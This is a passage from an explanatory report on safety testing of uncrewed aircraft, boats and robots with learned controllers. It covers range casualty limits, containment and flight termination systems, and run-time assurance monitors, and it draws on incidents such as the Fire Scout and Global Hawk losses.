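Analysts can also use the crash rate of a similar aircraft. Under the supplement, they could use records from the Pioneer, an early military drone, for a variant of the Pioneer, but not for a new drone that takes off vertically. Learned software makes such comparisons less reliable, because two aircraft with the same wings and engine may have controllers that learned very different behavior.

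### The limits for rockets and missiles

The Range Commanders Council's 2023 standard for rockets, missiles and artillery, RCC 321-23, does not apply to uncrewed aircraft, but its limits are a useful comparison. The standard sets these limits mainly per mission, with separate ones for each individual and for everyone combined.

| Limit on casualties | General public | Mission-essential and neighbouring personnel |
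|---|---|---|
| Probability for any one person, per mission | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number in the whole group, per mission | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Expected number in the whole group, per year | 0.003 | 0.03 |

A further clause limits neighbouring personnel, counted by themselves, to 0.0002 expected casualties per mission.

One rocket launch may therefore pose as much risk to the public as 100 hours of drone flying at the limit. This is less alarming given that a launch is usually over quickly, while a drone can fly every day. But the lack of a yearly cap is a weakness of the hourly limit, because a busy programme can keep adding to the total risk while meeting the limit every hour.

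The 2018 criteria also don't limit the risk to any one person. Suppose a farmer lives alone under the point where the imagined jet circles after losing its control link. The expected casualties might be acceptable because only one person is exposed, even though that person bears nearly all the risk. Under the rocket standard, an analyst would also have to check the farmer's own chance of injury.

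The rocket standard also deals more explicitly with uncertainty in launch risk estimates, which the council acknowledges can span several orders of magnitude. The range can leave out the uncertainty if the estimate is below a third of the collective limit, but above that it should calculate the uncertainty before allowing the launch. The 2018 criteria have no such rule. If they did, the range would need to calculate the uncertainty in the jet's first result, because 5 × 10⁻⁷ is half the limit.

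### Hazards that nobody has identified

The Range Commanders Council's method for epistemic hazards starts from outcomes rather than causes, so it suits learned software well, although the criteria do not mention machine learning. The team lists the dangerous outcomes that could occur and identifies those for which it has no adequate barrier or backup plan. It must also account for untried emergency procedures.

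The method works less well when a range has to decide how far to trust the aircraft. Ranges relax their controls as a system matures, and the criteria define maturity as consistent, safe performance "in a variety of conditions". The definition is sensible for learned software, but the criteria give no way to measure variety, and a team could collect 300 hours in clear weather over the same stretch of desert.

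The bound on the crash rate also depends on assumptions that learned software can easily break. The supplement assumes that failures are random and occur at a constant rate, and that neither the aircraft nor its surroundings change. It warns that these assumptions may not hold on early flights. With a learned controller, they may not hold later either, because the controller can fail every time it meets a particular situation, retraining can change its behaviour, and a new location can change how often that situation arises.

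Suppose the imagined jet crashes whenever its leader banks in front of a bright cloud, which happens once in 1,000 hours at a desert range. The jet then has about a 74 per cent chance of flying 300 hours without a crash. At a cloudy coastal range, the same situation might arise once in ten hours. The jet would then crash at about ten times the supposed upper bound, with no change to its software. A project must reassess its hazards when it changes range, but this would help only if someone suspected that clouds mattered.

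Failures can also be most common where the most people are. A 100-hour programme might spend 99 hours over desert with one person per ten square kilometres, and one hour over a village with 100 people per square kilometre. If the jet is equally likely to crash at any point in the programme, at a rate of 0.001 per hour, the expected casualties are about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the programme passes. But a controller trained on desert images might fail when roofs come into view. If all the crashes happen over the village and the average crash rate is unchanged, the expected casualties rise to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, fifty times the limit. The requirement to route flights around crowded places gives some protection, because it applies even when the average is within the limit.

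Containment is therefore by far the strongest part of the criteria for a learned system. A calculation can still be useful if the analyst assumes a very high crash rate, but a low rate estimated from incident-free flight hours deserves little trust unless those hours covered the conditions of the next flight. Qualitative judgement makes clear who accepted the risk, because a commander signs for it, but it does not make an unknown failure less likely.

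### British and European alternatives

Britain's military rule for remotely piloted aircraft, *RA2320 Issue 5*, requires the people responsible for military flying to keep risk to life both tolerable and "As Low As Reasonably Practicable", so passing a numerical limit would not be enough. If the imagined company could halve the number of people under its route by moving it a few kilometres at little cost, it would need a good reason not to, even though the original route would already pass the American casualty test. The British approach is useful for learned software because nobody needs to know the crash rate to see that the new route is safer. However, people can disagree about what is reasonable, and those on a project under pressure may judge many precautions impracticable.

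European civil regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. An operator first classifies the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the two classifications together determine an assurance level from I to VI. The higher the level, the more evidence the operator needs about factors such as the drone's design, maintenance and crew training.

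Each level corresponds to an assumed rate of losing control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Estonia's transport administration, gives the rate as 10 to the power of minus the level, per flight hour. That puts a level II operation at less than one loss of control in 100 hours, which happens to match the bound from 300 crash-free hours. The American analyst would get that figure by counting hours, while the European operator gets it by meeting the level's requirements. The European method avoids thousands of hours of flying for a new aircraft, but the rate remains an assumption. Good maintenance and a well-trained crew are weak evidence of how often a learned controller will meet a situation it handles badly.

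SORA also distinguishes losing control of a drone from letting it escape. A drone escapes only if the operator loses control, the drone doesn't crash inside its planned area or the surrounding buffer, and the containment measures fail. Suppose the operator loses control once in 100 hours, one in ten of those drones would fly beyond the buffer if nothing stopped it, and containment fails once in 100 attempts. A drone would then escape about once in 100,000 hours. But the true rate would be far higher if the same fault could both misdirect the controller and disable the containment. For example, if both depend on one satellite navigation receiver, a false position could send the drone towards the boundary while the containment software calculates that it is still inside.

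## How is a test vehicle kept inside its assigned area?

Ranges keep a vehicle inside its area with several layers: cleared air and ground, tracking, a routine for a lost control link, a software boundary, and a system that ends the flight. A layer helps only if it still works after a fault that the others failed to contain, so much of the engineering goes into keeping the layers independent.

### Cleared space and independent tracking

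The reserved block of airspace and the empty ground below it are the first layer of protection. Under the Range Commanders Council's 2018 criteria, operators and air traffic controllers need procedures in case this layer fails. These must cover another aircraft entering the block, either group or both losing track of the jet, and the jet leaving the block with nobody directing it.

The range tracks the jet with its own radar and cameras because a navigation fault could make both the jet's reported position and its steering wrong at the same time. Before a test, staff check that this equipment covers the planned flight well enough to support a decision to recall the jet or end its flight. A hill that doesn't block the view of an aircraft at 6,000 metres can hide one at 100 metres. The council warns that ranges may not be able to provide this extra layer of safety for newer, higher-performance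 vehicles.

### When the control link drops

If the link drops, the aircraft switches to a "fly home" routine like the imagined jet's. Range staff have to confirm that this routine will keep the aircraft inside its assigned airspace wherever the link drops. On an L-shaped range, for example, a straight route home could start and end inside the boundary but cross a village outside it.

The routine can also fail to run. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Instead of returning to base, it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. It flew 23 miles, according to a Navy captain's statement quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). In CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman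 said that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the city and that controllers brought it back about 20 minutes after losing contact. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted Fire Scout operations while it changed the software, according to FlightGlobal (2010).

After the Fire Scout's onboard lost-link routine failed, the operators recovered the aircraft by switching to another ground control station. The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours, but flight hours are a poor measure of a lost-link routine because it runs only when the link drops.

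### Software boundaries

A geofence is a boundary stored in software. A computer repeatedly checks the vehicle's position against the boundary and, if the vehicle reaches it, warns the operator, turns the vehicle back or ends the flight. The geofence needs no radio link, so it can still work when the operators have lost contact with the vehicle.

The computer has to check the vehicle's position often enough for its speed. With one check per second, a jet flying at 150 metres per second travels 150 metres between checks, plus any distance it covers during sensor and response delays. Planners also have to draw the boundary correctly, because a digital signature on the boundary file can reveal changes made since the range approved it, but not a wrong coordinate in the approved version.

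Many geofences run on the same autopilot that flies the vehicle and use the same satellite receiver. That makes them useful against an operator's mistake or a badly planned route, but weak against a fault in the autopilot or receiver.

### Flight termination

The last layer is a termination system that ends the flight. Traditionally, the range safety officer sends one radio command to arm it and a second to fire it. A receiver on the vehicle passes the second command directly to the equipment that stops the flight. On an aircraft, this equipment may shut down the engine and move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide. Nobody can reverse the termination once it starts. Range staff normally operate the console, and the developer may not activate the system without their approval.

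The main American standard is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319. It applies when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system. The standard requires the system to work independently of everything else on the vehicle, because the officer needs it most when something else has failed. A shared radio could fail with the control link, and a shared processor could freeze with the software under test. A fault in a shared power supply could disable both the autopilot and the termination system, and a fault in a shared navigation sensor could hide the need for termination.

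Suppose the jet's software sends it towards the boundary on one flight in 100, and the termination system fails once in 1,000 uses. If the two failures are independent, the jet escapes on one flight in 100,000. Now suppose a tenth of the software failures come from a faulty power supply that also disables the termination system. The jet then escapes on about one flight in 1,000, a hundred times as often, although each system looks just as reliable when engineers test it alone.

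Under RCC 319, the range can approve a component that the termination system shares with the rest of the vehicle if the developer demonstrates that sharing it won't make termination less reliable. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot may have one dedicated termination path and use its ordinary control link as the backup, if the control link can't override the dedicated path. A cautious range would allow few such exceptions for a learned controller, because engineers can't list everything the controller might do to a shared component.

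RCC 319 requires the same reliability that the 2001 supplement suggests for hardware safeguards, at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need about 3,000 successful terminations in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Destroying 3,000 jets isn't feasible, so the council accepts compliance with the rest of the standard as meeting the requirement. Developers duplicate critical parts and mount them apart, so that one impact or electrical fault can't disable both. They test components under heat, shock and vibration, then check the whole system before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction from engineering practice, and few individual systems have a record long enough to confirm it.

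### Where the termination line lies

The officer has to act well before the jet reaches the boundary, because it keeps moving while people and equipment respond and then travels further as it falls. Planners mark a termination line inside the boundary to allow for this. Suppose the jet flies level at 150 metres per second, 6,000 metres above the ground, straight towards the boundary, and the delay is four seconds: one for the radar and displays, two and a half for the officer to recognise the problem and act, and half a second for the radio system and onboard equipment. The officer accounts for most of the delay. RCC 319 says that most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second between the command and the termination action.

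During those four seconds the jet travels 150 × 4 = 600 metres. Without air resistance, it then takes this long to fall:

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = √(2 × 6,000 / 9.81) ≈ 35 seconds

The vehicle keeps its forward speed as it falls and covers another 150 × 35 metres, or about 5.2 kilometres. The termination line must therefore be at least 5.9 kilometres inside the boundary, after rounding up. At twice the speed, the distance doubles to nearly 12 kilometres.

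Air resistance slows a compact wreck, so it lands short of the calculated point. Light pieces and parachutes stay in the air much longer, and the wind can carry them further. RCC 319 therefore requires planners to allow for the worst-case wind. For the panel and the parachute, the comparison below uses a wind of 10 metres per second towards the boundary and ignores their remaining forward speed.

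| What happens after the four-second delay | Distance from the termination line to the landing point |
|---|---|
| The jet falls without drag or wind | 5.9 km |
| A loose panel sinks at 10 m/s in the wind | 6.6 km |
| The jet sinks at 6 m/s under a parachute in the wind | 10.6 km |
| The jet glides 10 metres forward for each metre it descends | 60.6 km |

Shutting down the engine is not enough, because the aircraft could still glide out of its assigned area. RCC 319 calls for termination to leave an aircraft unstable and unable to glide, which wrecks a vehicle that might have landed safely. A parachute could save the jet and soften the impact, but the range would need almost twice as much room as for a fall without one.

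### Terminating the wrong flight

RCC 319's reliability figure covers whether the system works when the officer needs it, but the system can also end a flight that had nothing wrong with it. The US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, this way on 29 March 1999. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) reports that the aircraft was flying normally when it received the arm and destruct commands from an uninvolved range. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* says it was at 41,000 feet over China Lake in California. The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where another team was testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month.

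The drone's termination system worked as designed, shutting down the engine, erasing classified data and setting the control surfaces for a spiral (Time, *The Pentagon Capers*). The $45 million aircraft crashed about 20 minutes into its flight. The Air Force's announcement the next day, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999), reported no injuries or property damage on the ground. The aircraft came down inside a restricted area, so the cleared ground protected people from a failure of the termination system itself.

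The mistake was in radio frequency planning. FlightGlobal (2000) reported that the Air Force required ranges to coordinate frequencies only within their own training area, and Edwards and Nellis belonged to different areas. According to Norris, the transmitter was more than 250 kilometres from the aircraft. The radio horizon from 41,000 feet is roughly 460 kilometres, so the aircraft was well within range. The separate arm command did not help because the team at Nellis was testing the whole sequence, including that command.

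A similar loss followed in November 2001. About 55 seconds after a target missile launched from Kodiak, Alaska, the range tried to switch control of the missile's termination receiver from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft. The switch triggered the destruct action, although the missile was on course and under control (NASA, *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile*, 2001).

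These two accidents helped prompt the development of encrypted termination links. The standard older system used three tones in a simple sequence, and a receiver could not identify which range had sent them. The new system uses encrypted digital messages. Tow (2011) reports in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* that it had supported about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure by March 2011. Those successes alone show only that its reliability is at least about 0.96, with 95 per cent confidence.

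Encryption blocks commands from unauthorised senders, but not mistaken commands from an authorised console. Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter* describes a 2011 incident in which an operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct procedure. The aircraft survived because the procedure required several more steps. Each added step makes an accidental termination less likely, but also gives the officer more to do in the few seconds available for a real one.

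The same trade-off affects automatic termination after a radio failure. RCC 319 allows a fail-safe that ends the flight when the receiver loses its signal for longer than a set time. With a short limit, a brief fade could destroy a healthy aircraft, but a three-second limit lets the jet fly another 450 metres before the fail-safe acts. If a vehicle has two receivers, designers can connect them so that the fail-safe acts only when both detect a fault. If each receiver independently detects a false fault on one flight in 100, the range would lose a healthy jet about once in 50 flights when either receiver can trigger the fail-safe, but once in 10,000 when both must agree. The officer's command still works through either receiver, so the connection doesn't weaken deliberate termination.

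Ranges generally accept more wrongful terminations to avoid a single escape, which is reasonable over empty ground. The developer bears most of the loss, and RCC 319 requires the developer to accept that risk formally. But there may also be people in nearby aircraft. When the Global Hawk rolled onto its back and dived, a crewed F-16 was following it. In the imagined company's pursuit test, a wrongful termination could send the jet towards the pilot it was following.

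### Moving the decision on board

An officer can't terminate a flight by radio if the signal doesn't reach the vehicle. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) puts the typical radio horizon at 40 to 60 kilometres, which is consistent with a vehicle flying 100 to 200 metres above the sea. A long-range missile soon flies beyond that distance. The range could station relay aircraft along the route, but they need crews, fuel and their own radio frequencies. A satellite in high orbit covers a larger area, but the signal's round trip takes about 240 milliseconds, before any processing.

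An autonomous flight termination system uses a dedicated computer on the vehicle to determine whether to end the flight. Before the flight, planners write rules that define where the vehicle may go and how it may move, and engineers load them into the computer. During the flight, the computer combines satellite navigation data with measurements of acceleration and rotation, checks the result against the rules, and starts termination if the vehicle breaks one. The system arms itself only in planned phases of the flight, so that a fault on the launch pad can't trigger termination.

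NASA first flew test hardware for an autonomous flight termination system on a sounding rocket from White Sands in April 2006. Agte and colleagues report that these systems are now standard equipment on NASA and US Space Force launches, but that the other services had not adopted them by December 2025. Under RCC 319, an autonomous system may replace the range safety officer's radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The system needs at least two independent tracking sources, and neither may drop out for more than three seconds.

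Removing the officer's reaction time saves relatively little space when the vehicle is flying high. Cutting the total delay from four seconds to half a second moves the jet's termination line from 5.9 to 5.3 kilometres inside the boundary, because the jet covers most of that distance while falling. At a height of 150 metres, it would travel only about 830 metres during the fall, so the same saving of 525 metres matters much more. For most long-range tests, the stronger reason to move the decision on board is that it no longer depends on a radio link.

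The change also means that people must make much of the judgement before the flight. An officer who sees the jet cross the line slightly while already turning back might wait a second, but an onboard computer will wait only if somebody wrote that exception into its rules. Somebody also has to decide in advance what the computer should do when its two tracking sources disagree. An officer could have looked at a camera image or called the operators, but might also have hesitated too long over destroying an expensive aircraft. Written rules are more consistent, and safety staff can test them against thousands of simulated flights. Their weakness is situations that nobody considered, such as a ship entering the cleared area after launch.

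This trade suits learned controllers fairly well because the rules concern only where the vehicle is and how it moves, so nobody has to understand why the controller chose a turn. RCC 319 requires independent checks of all termination software and new approval after every change, which is a strong practical reason to write the rules by hand. Rules that correct a manoeuvre and let the test continue are harder to write, because the computer has to find a safe way to keep flying.

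### One officer and several vehicles

In tests of drone teams, each officer has to watch more vehicles. The encrypted system that Tow describes was due to support five vehicles per mission and two missions at once. If each vehicle has its own address, an officer can end one flight without ending the others, but has to pick the right vehicle under pressure.

If the officer needs three seconds for each decision, terminating five vehicles that stray together will take 15 seconds. The last will travel for 12 seconds longer than if it had strayed alone, or another 1.8 kilometres at 150 metres per second. Five copies of the same learned controller may all respond in the same way to the same cloud or false radio signal, so they are more likely to stray together than vehicles that fail independently. The range can fly fewer vehicles, assign more officers, move the termination line inwards or give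 each vehicle its own autonomous termination system. A single command that terminates the whole team would be quick, but one mistaken order would then lose every vehicle.

### Boats and ground robots

Boats and ground robots usually have an emergency stop instead of flight termination. As with aircraft, the stop command should reach the engine or brakes without passing through the software under test. A ground robot moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres during a one-second delay and another 12.5 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. The exclusion zone, which people may not enter during the test, therefore has to extend at least 22.5 metres ahead of the robot, and further if the ground is muddy or slopes downhill. The brakes should also hold when the power fails, or the robot may roll away after stopping.

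A boat has no brakes, so after its engine stops it coasts and then drifts with the wind and current. A current of one metre per second carries it 3.6 kilometres in an hour, so a boat that stops inside the exclusion zone can drift out before anyone reaches it. The test team needs an anchor or a support boat ready to tow it, and a way to warn other vessels about the disabled boat. Towing brings the crew close to the failed boat, and the Navy's accident in June 2025 is a good reason to physically disconnect the engine before anyone attaches the line.

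## Can an onboard monitor stop an unsafe action in time?

Flight termination protects people by destroying the vehicle. Run-time assurance intervenes earlier, while the vehicle can still recover and the test can continue. A simple, trusted monitor checks the commands of an untrusted controller and overrides any that would soon break a safety limit. Whether the override comes in time depends mainly on how much room the vehicle needs to recover, which engineers can calculate without understanding the controller.

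### The monitor, the backup and the switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design called Simplex. Its primary controller does the job under test and may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. A backup controller only brings the vehicle to safety, for example by climbing, circling or braking. The monitor repeatedly predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the vehicle. If the backup could still save the vehicle from there, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a switch hands control to the backup. On the imagined jet, the backup might turn away from the aircraft ahead and then fly level.

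This design suits learned controllers because engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. They verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, and that work gets no harder as the network grows. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job. The extra equipment costs money, can fail and gives an attacker another target.

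Designers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the primary controller may repeat the command that triggered the switch, and the vehicle will jerk back and forth between the two controllers. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as reaching a set height, or until a person releases the latch.

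ASTM International covers these designs in F3269, its standard for limiting the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain complex software. The first edition, from 2017, follows the Simplex pattern and allows several backups, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid no-fly zones. The 2021 edition also allows designs that adjust a command without replacing it.

### A minimum altitude

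Suppose the jet must stay above a minimum altitude and is descending at 50 metres per second. Its backup can pull up with an upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, but the sensors, computer and control surfaces take 0.2 seconds to respond. The jet descends 50 × 0.2 = 10 metres during the delay. While it pulls up, it descends a further

*v*² / (2*a*) = 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres,

where *v* is the descent rate and *a* is the upward acceleration. The monitor therefore has to act at least 135 metres above the minimum. If the altimeter can read up to 30 metres too high, the monitor has to act when the reading is 165 metres above it. Doubling the descent rate to 100 metres per second raises the distance to 520 metres, even with a perfect altimeter, because the pull-up distance grows with the square of the speed.

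Checking the altitude alone would not be enough. A jet one metre above the minimum is still within the limit, but if it is descending at 50 metres per second, no command can keep it there. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can go on obeying the limit. They write it as

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

Here *x* is the state of the vehicle, meaning the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its height and speed. The function *h* turns those numbers into a single safety margin. A positive margin means there is room to spare, and zero means that the vehicle has to begin its strongest recovery now. For the descending jet, leaving out the delay,

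*h*(*x*) = *y* − *v*² / (2*a*),

where *y* is the height above the minimum. At 200 metres and 50 metres per second, the margin is 200 − 125 = 75 metres.

Few vehicles have such a simple formula. For the others, the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight and check whether it stays within the limits. This method works better when the surroundings change, but small errors grow the further ahead the computer simulates.

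### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then applies the whole backup manoeuvre. A filter starts earlier and changes the command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a margin *h* that some available command can always keep from falling too fast. The filter accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

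The left side is the rate at which the margin changes over time, *t*, and is negative when the margin is shrinking. On the right, α is a function chosen by the designers that equals zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows. So the margin can shrink quickly when it is large, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at the edge of the safe set. If the controller's command breaks this rule, the filter picks the closest command that obeys it.

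For the jet, suppose the designers choose α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, so that the margin may shrink by at most half its current size per second. At a descent rate of 50 metres per second, the rule then requires an upward acceleration of at least 10 − 0.1*h*:

| Height above the minimum | Margin *h* | Least upward acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 225 m | 100 m | 0 m/s² |
| 175 m | 50 m | 5 m/s² |
| 145 m | 20 m | 8 m/s² |
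| 125 m | 0 m | 10 m/s² |

At 175 metres, the filter leaves a command of 7 metres per second squared unchanged, but it raises a command of 2 metres per second squared to 5. Each row uses a descent speed of 50 metres per second, although a working filter would already have slowed the jet before it reached the lower heights. A steeper α would make the filter act later and more abruptly.

The filter is gentler on the vehicle and anyone aboard, but it intervenes further from the limit and needs more computing. It also works only if the jet can carry out the command the rule requires. A designer who used height alone as the margin, without the pull-up distance, could create a filter that commands an impossible acceleration.

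### Ground collision avoidance

The best-established example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning and entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

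In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report that the system has saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

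That record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft when its controller has failed, in this case an unconscious person. It is weaker evidence for monitoring a learned controller in a complicated test. Auto GCAS, which took more than three decades of research, protects against one fixed hazard, the ground, with one familiar manoeuvre. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when equipment it needs has failed.

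### Tests on ranges

NASA flew an eight-motor drone with a monitor that checked for several dangers at once. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 flights at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. In the first 61, from August 2021 to July 2022, the monitor's computer only recorded the commands it would have sent. After checking those records, the team let the monitor command the autopilot on 54 more flights, ending in October 2023.

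The drone followed a triangular route over empty ground, inside a triangular geofence with sides of about 600 metres. The team added simulated buildings and crowds. If the drone came within 50 feet of a building, the monitor made it hover. If the pilot link was lost, the monitor sent the drone to a chosen landing place, and if the battery was nearly empty or satellite navigation was poor, it made the drone land at once. The monitor also estimated where the drone would fall if it lost control and how many people it might hurt there. When two dangers arose together, landing at once took priority, followed by flying to the landing place and then hovering.

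On one flight the monitor intervened four times, as planned. The last time, the drone was between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd when the monitor commanded an immediate landing. The pilot took over within seconds, but if the crowd had been real, the drone would have started descending towards it. A controlled descent may still be safer than a fall, but the monitor selected it from a priority list written before the flight.

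The NASA flights are good evidence that the software detected the planned dangers and sent the planned commands. They provide much less evidence about real emergencies, because the team did not damage the motors or autopilot in flight and used an assumed strong wind to raise the estimated chance of losing control.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed a monitor called the Watchdog specifically for testing autonomy on military ranges. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes it as part of a test system called TACE. Before a test, the test director sets the safety limits and the response to each violation. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly. The director can then repeat the run, change it or move to the next one, whereas the team would have lost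 the aircraft if it had used flight termination.

The laboratory and the Air Force flew ten scenarios with small Lynx aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base. In one, two aircraft searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close to the first aircraft. The Watchdog stopped the search and sent the aircraft to separate holding points. Other scenarios covered lost links, steep banking and forbidden areas. Lutz and colleagues call the tests a success but give no reaction times or closest distances, so it is hard to judge how much room a faster aircraft would need.

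The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tried a filter on a much faster aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024, which they believe were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their filter, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn back the way the aircraft came:

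command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the safe set. Blending commands this way means the computer doesn't have to search for the closest safe command, but it may change the pilot's command more than necessary.

Pilots tested Guardrails by trying to break its limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity). The aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it took a moment to respond to the corrected command. The team counted all 14 test points as passed. A test team could allow for the overshoot by setting the software limit slightly inside the real one.

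A human pilot flew these tests, although VISTA can also fly under the control of an AI pilot. The results are still relevant to AI pilots because the filter treats a dangerous command the same way whatever its source, and a human pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But a person soon notices the filter and adapts to it, while a learned controller trained without it may respond in ways nobody has seen.

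### Several vehicles and several boundaries

The minimum altitude in the example is fixed, but the safe distance from another aircraft depends on what that aircraft does next. Suppose the jet must stay 30 metres behind its leader, is closing at 20 metres per second, and can slow down at 5 metres per second squared. If the leader holds its speed, the jet needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing, so the monitor has to act when the gap is 70 metres. If the leader may slow down at 3 metres per second squared at the same time, the jet needs 100 metres, so the monitor has to act at 130 metres. If the leader can slow down as hard as the jet, braking alone may not be enough at any distance, and the jet has to turn away.

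Stopping an unsafe action in time is harder with more vehicles. Five vehicles form ten pairs that could collide, and 20 form 190. A manoeuvre that avoids one neighbour may send the vehicle towards another, or towards the edge of the range.

Small robots show that the problem is sometimes manageable. At the Robotarium, a laboratory with an arena of 12 by 14 feet, anyone can submit code to control a group of wheeled robots. The staff don't check the code for safety, but barrier functions keep the robots apart whatever it commands. Unlike a jet, which has to keep moving, these robots can stop almost anywhere, so their safe sets are fairly easy to calculate.

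For aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. An integrated monitor looks for one manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, such as a turn that avoids another aircraft without hitting the ground, but it takes longer to develop and costs more. The other approach uses a separate monitor for each danger and a rule that deals with the most urgent danger first. These monitors are easier to check and replace, but the aircraft may leave its assigned area while it avoids the ground. On a test range, planners can avoid many of these conflicts by giving each vehicle its own height band, unless the purpose of the test is to fly close together.

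### Wrong measurements and shared faults

A monitor can act only on its sensor readings, and it relies on a model of how the vehicle will respond. The 30-metre allowance protects the jet only if the altimeter is never wrong by more than 30 metres. Small errors in the descent rate or the model can matter just as much. If the jet is descending at 55 metres per second when the sensors read 50, it needs 162 metres to recover instead of 135. If the reading is correct but the jet is heavier than the model assumes and can pull up at only 8 metres per second squared, it needs 166 metres.

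Engineers can design a filter for the worst case within stated limits, such as the strongest expected wind and the largest expected sensor error. This works well for errors they can bound, but not for a sensor that fails completely. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own inputs and does not act if a system it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. When Auto GCAS does not act, the pilot loses its protection, perhaps without much warning. A test team can end the run whenever the monitor becomes unavailable.

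A monitor is harder to make independent when it needs the vehicle's ordinary equipment to carry out its commands. NASA's monitor ran on its own computers, and the team at Edwards put the Watchdog on a separate processor so that a crash in the autonomy software could not disable it. But both sent their commands to the ordinary autopilot. Ancel and colleagues accept that a full version would need an independent, trusted controller in case the autopilot failed.

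In the YFQ-42A crash, the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance, so a monitor that ordered the same autopilot to climb might not have helped. A monitor that used the same incorrect weight in its predictions could also have started the climb too late. Any hazard analysis of a monitored neural controller has to include these shared faults. The range still needs its own tracking and flight termination system, because they can work after the monitor and the autopilot have both failed.

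### Needless interventions

Every allowance for error makes the monitor act earlier than it usually needs to. With the 30-metre allowance, the jet pulls up 0.6 seconds early if the altimeter is accurate. That may be harmless when the jet is flying alone, but it could spoil a test point or surprise the pilot of a nearby aircraft. Frequent interventions also prevent testers from seeing what the learned controller would have done.

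The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The jet's 0.6 seconds meets that standard. At the same descent rate, 1.5 seconds corresponds to a total allowance of just under 75 metres.

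Interrupting a flight matters less to a test team than to a fighter pilot, so the team can accept more false alarms. Before giving the monitor any control, the team can look for false alarms by recording when it would have intervened, as NASA did on 61 flights. The danger is that a team under pressure to collect data may keep shrinking the allowances until the interventions stop.

### Controllers that come to depend on the monitor

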